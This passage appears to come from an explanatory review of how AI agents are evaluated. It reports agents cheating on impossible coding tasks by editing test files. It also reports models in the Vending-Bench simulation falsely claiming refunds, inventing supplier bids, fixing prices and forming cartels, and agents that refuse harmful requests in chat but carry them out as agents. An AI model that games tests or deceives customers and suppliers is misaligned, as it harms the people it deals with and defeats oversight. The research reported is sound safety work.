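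Making test files read-only prevents only some kinds of cheating. It helped a good deal with Opus 4.1, because Claude models cheated mainly by editing those files, but GPT-5 used several other methods. Hiding the tests eliminated almost all successful cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the legitimate tasks.

These rates come from 2025 models given impossible tasks, which are unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents cheat in ordinary work. The comparisons are still informative because the same model cheated far more or less often after its prompt or loop was changed.

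### An agent told to maximise profit

An instruction can also encourage bad conduct by making one goal outweigh everything else. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, according to Futurism. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model earned some of that money by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund, deceiving suppliers about its past purchases and trying to coordinate prices with competitors.

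Later models did not consistently behave better in the same simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking practices. It also earned less. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that some of the old tactics returned. Fable 5 invented a competing offer to put pressure on a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In a direct contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. It also formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations.

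Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the vending test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reports that the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

The models presumably received the same prompt, so Opus 4.8 behaved better than Fable 5 because of differences between the models. The prompt may still have made all of them behave worse. To measure that effect, a tester would have to run the same model with an instruction to make a profit honestly. A model might also treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed, much as a generally honest person may bluff at poker. But a model that reads "whatever it takes" as permission to cheat customers would be a risky choice for a real business, whose owner might write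 something similar without meaning it literally.

Milder pressure had little effect in Huyut's bank. When the customer was impatient and the prompt mentioned that the bank measured satisfaction and sales, violations rose from 8.8% to 9.7%, which could be chance. That prompt kept the rules in place and stated them clearly, whereas the vending prompt puts profit above everything else. The vending prompt may bring out the same disregard for context that researchers call blind goal-directedness in computer-use agents.

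### What a questionnaire can establish

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that asking a model what it would do is a poor way to find out what an agent will do. Many safety benchmarks describe a situation in a few sentences and offer a choice of actions. One asks the model to imagine being a babysitter and to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to deadly danger. A tester who treats the answer as evidence about an agent has to assume that the model will behave inside a scaffold as it said it would.

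They give four reasons to doubt this. An agent's inputs are long and messy, it has to compose its own actions, those actions change its situation, and its scaffold adds memory and planning that alter how it makes decisions. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at that company might instead learn of the replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it a question or point out that it faces a moral choice.

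The best evidence that models behave differently as agents than in chat comes from direct comparisons. In experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data while acting as autonomous agents in experiments. Case studies like these show that such behaviour occurs, but not how well a questionnaire would have predicted it.

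Some of the other evidence is weaker. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that scaffolds greatly improve models' scores in mathematics and programming. But an agent can become more capable without becoming less honest. They also stress that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. This makes a single answer unreliable, though an average over many wordings might still help predict which of two models behaves better as an agent. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open, and accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for models used only in chat.

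Gringras's small average effects for two scaffolds do not refute the argument, because the scaffolded models were still answering questionnaires, and their few tools could not affect anything outside the conversation. Huyut's agents could move money, and their false denials are a concrete case of safe words accompanying an unsafe action. However, Huyut did not give the same models a questionnaire about the bank's rules, so nobody knows how well their answers would have predicted their behavior.

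Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend testing agents in realistic situations where they have a real opportunity to misbehave. To check that such a test works, researchers could run it on models deliberately trained to have a fault and see whether it detects the fault. But a good result would apply mainly to the scaffolds tested. A developer can't try every scaffold that customers will build, and even a small change can matter. In the simulated bank, Qwen ranked second in the plain loop but last when the rules were in a search tool instead of the prompt.
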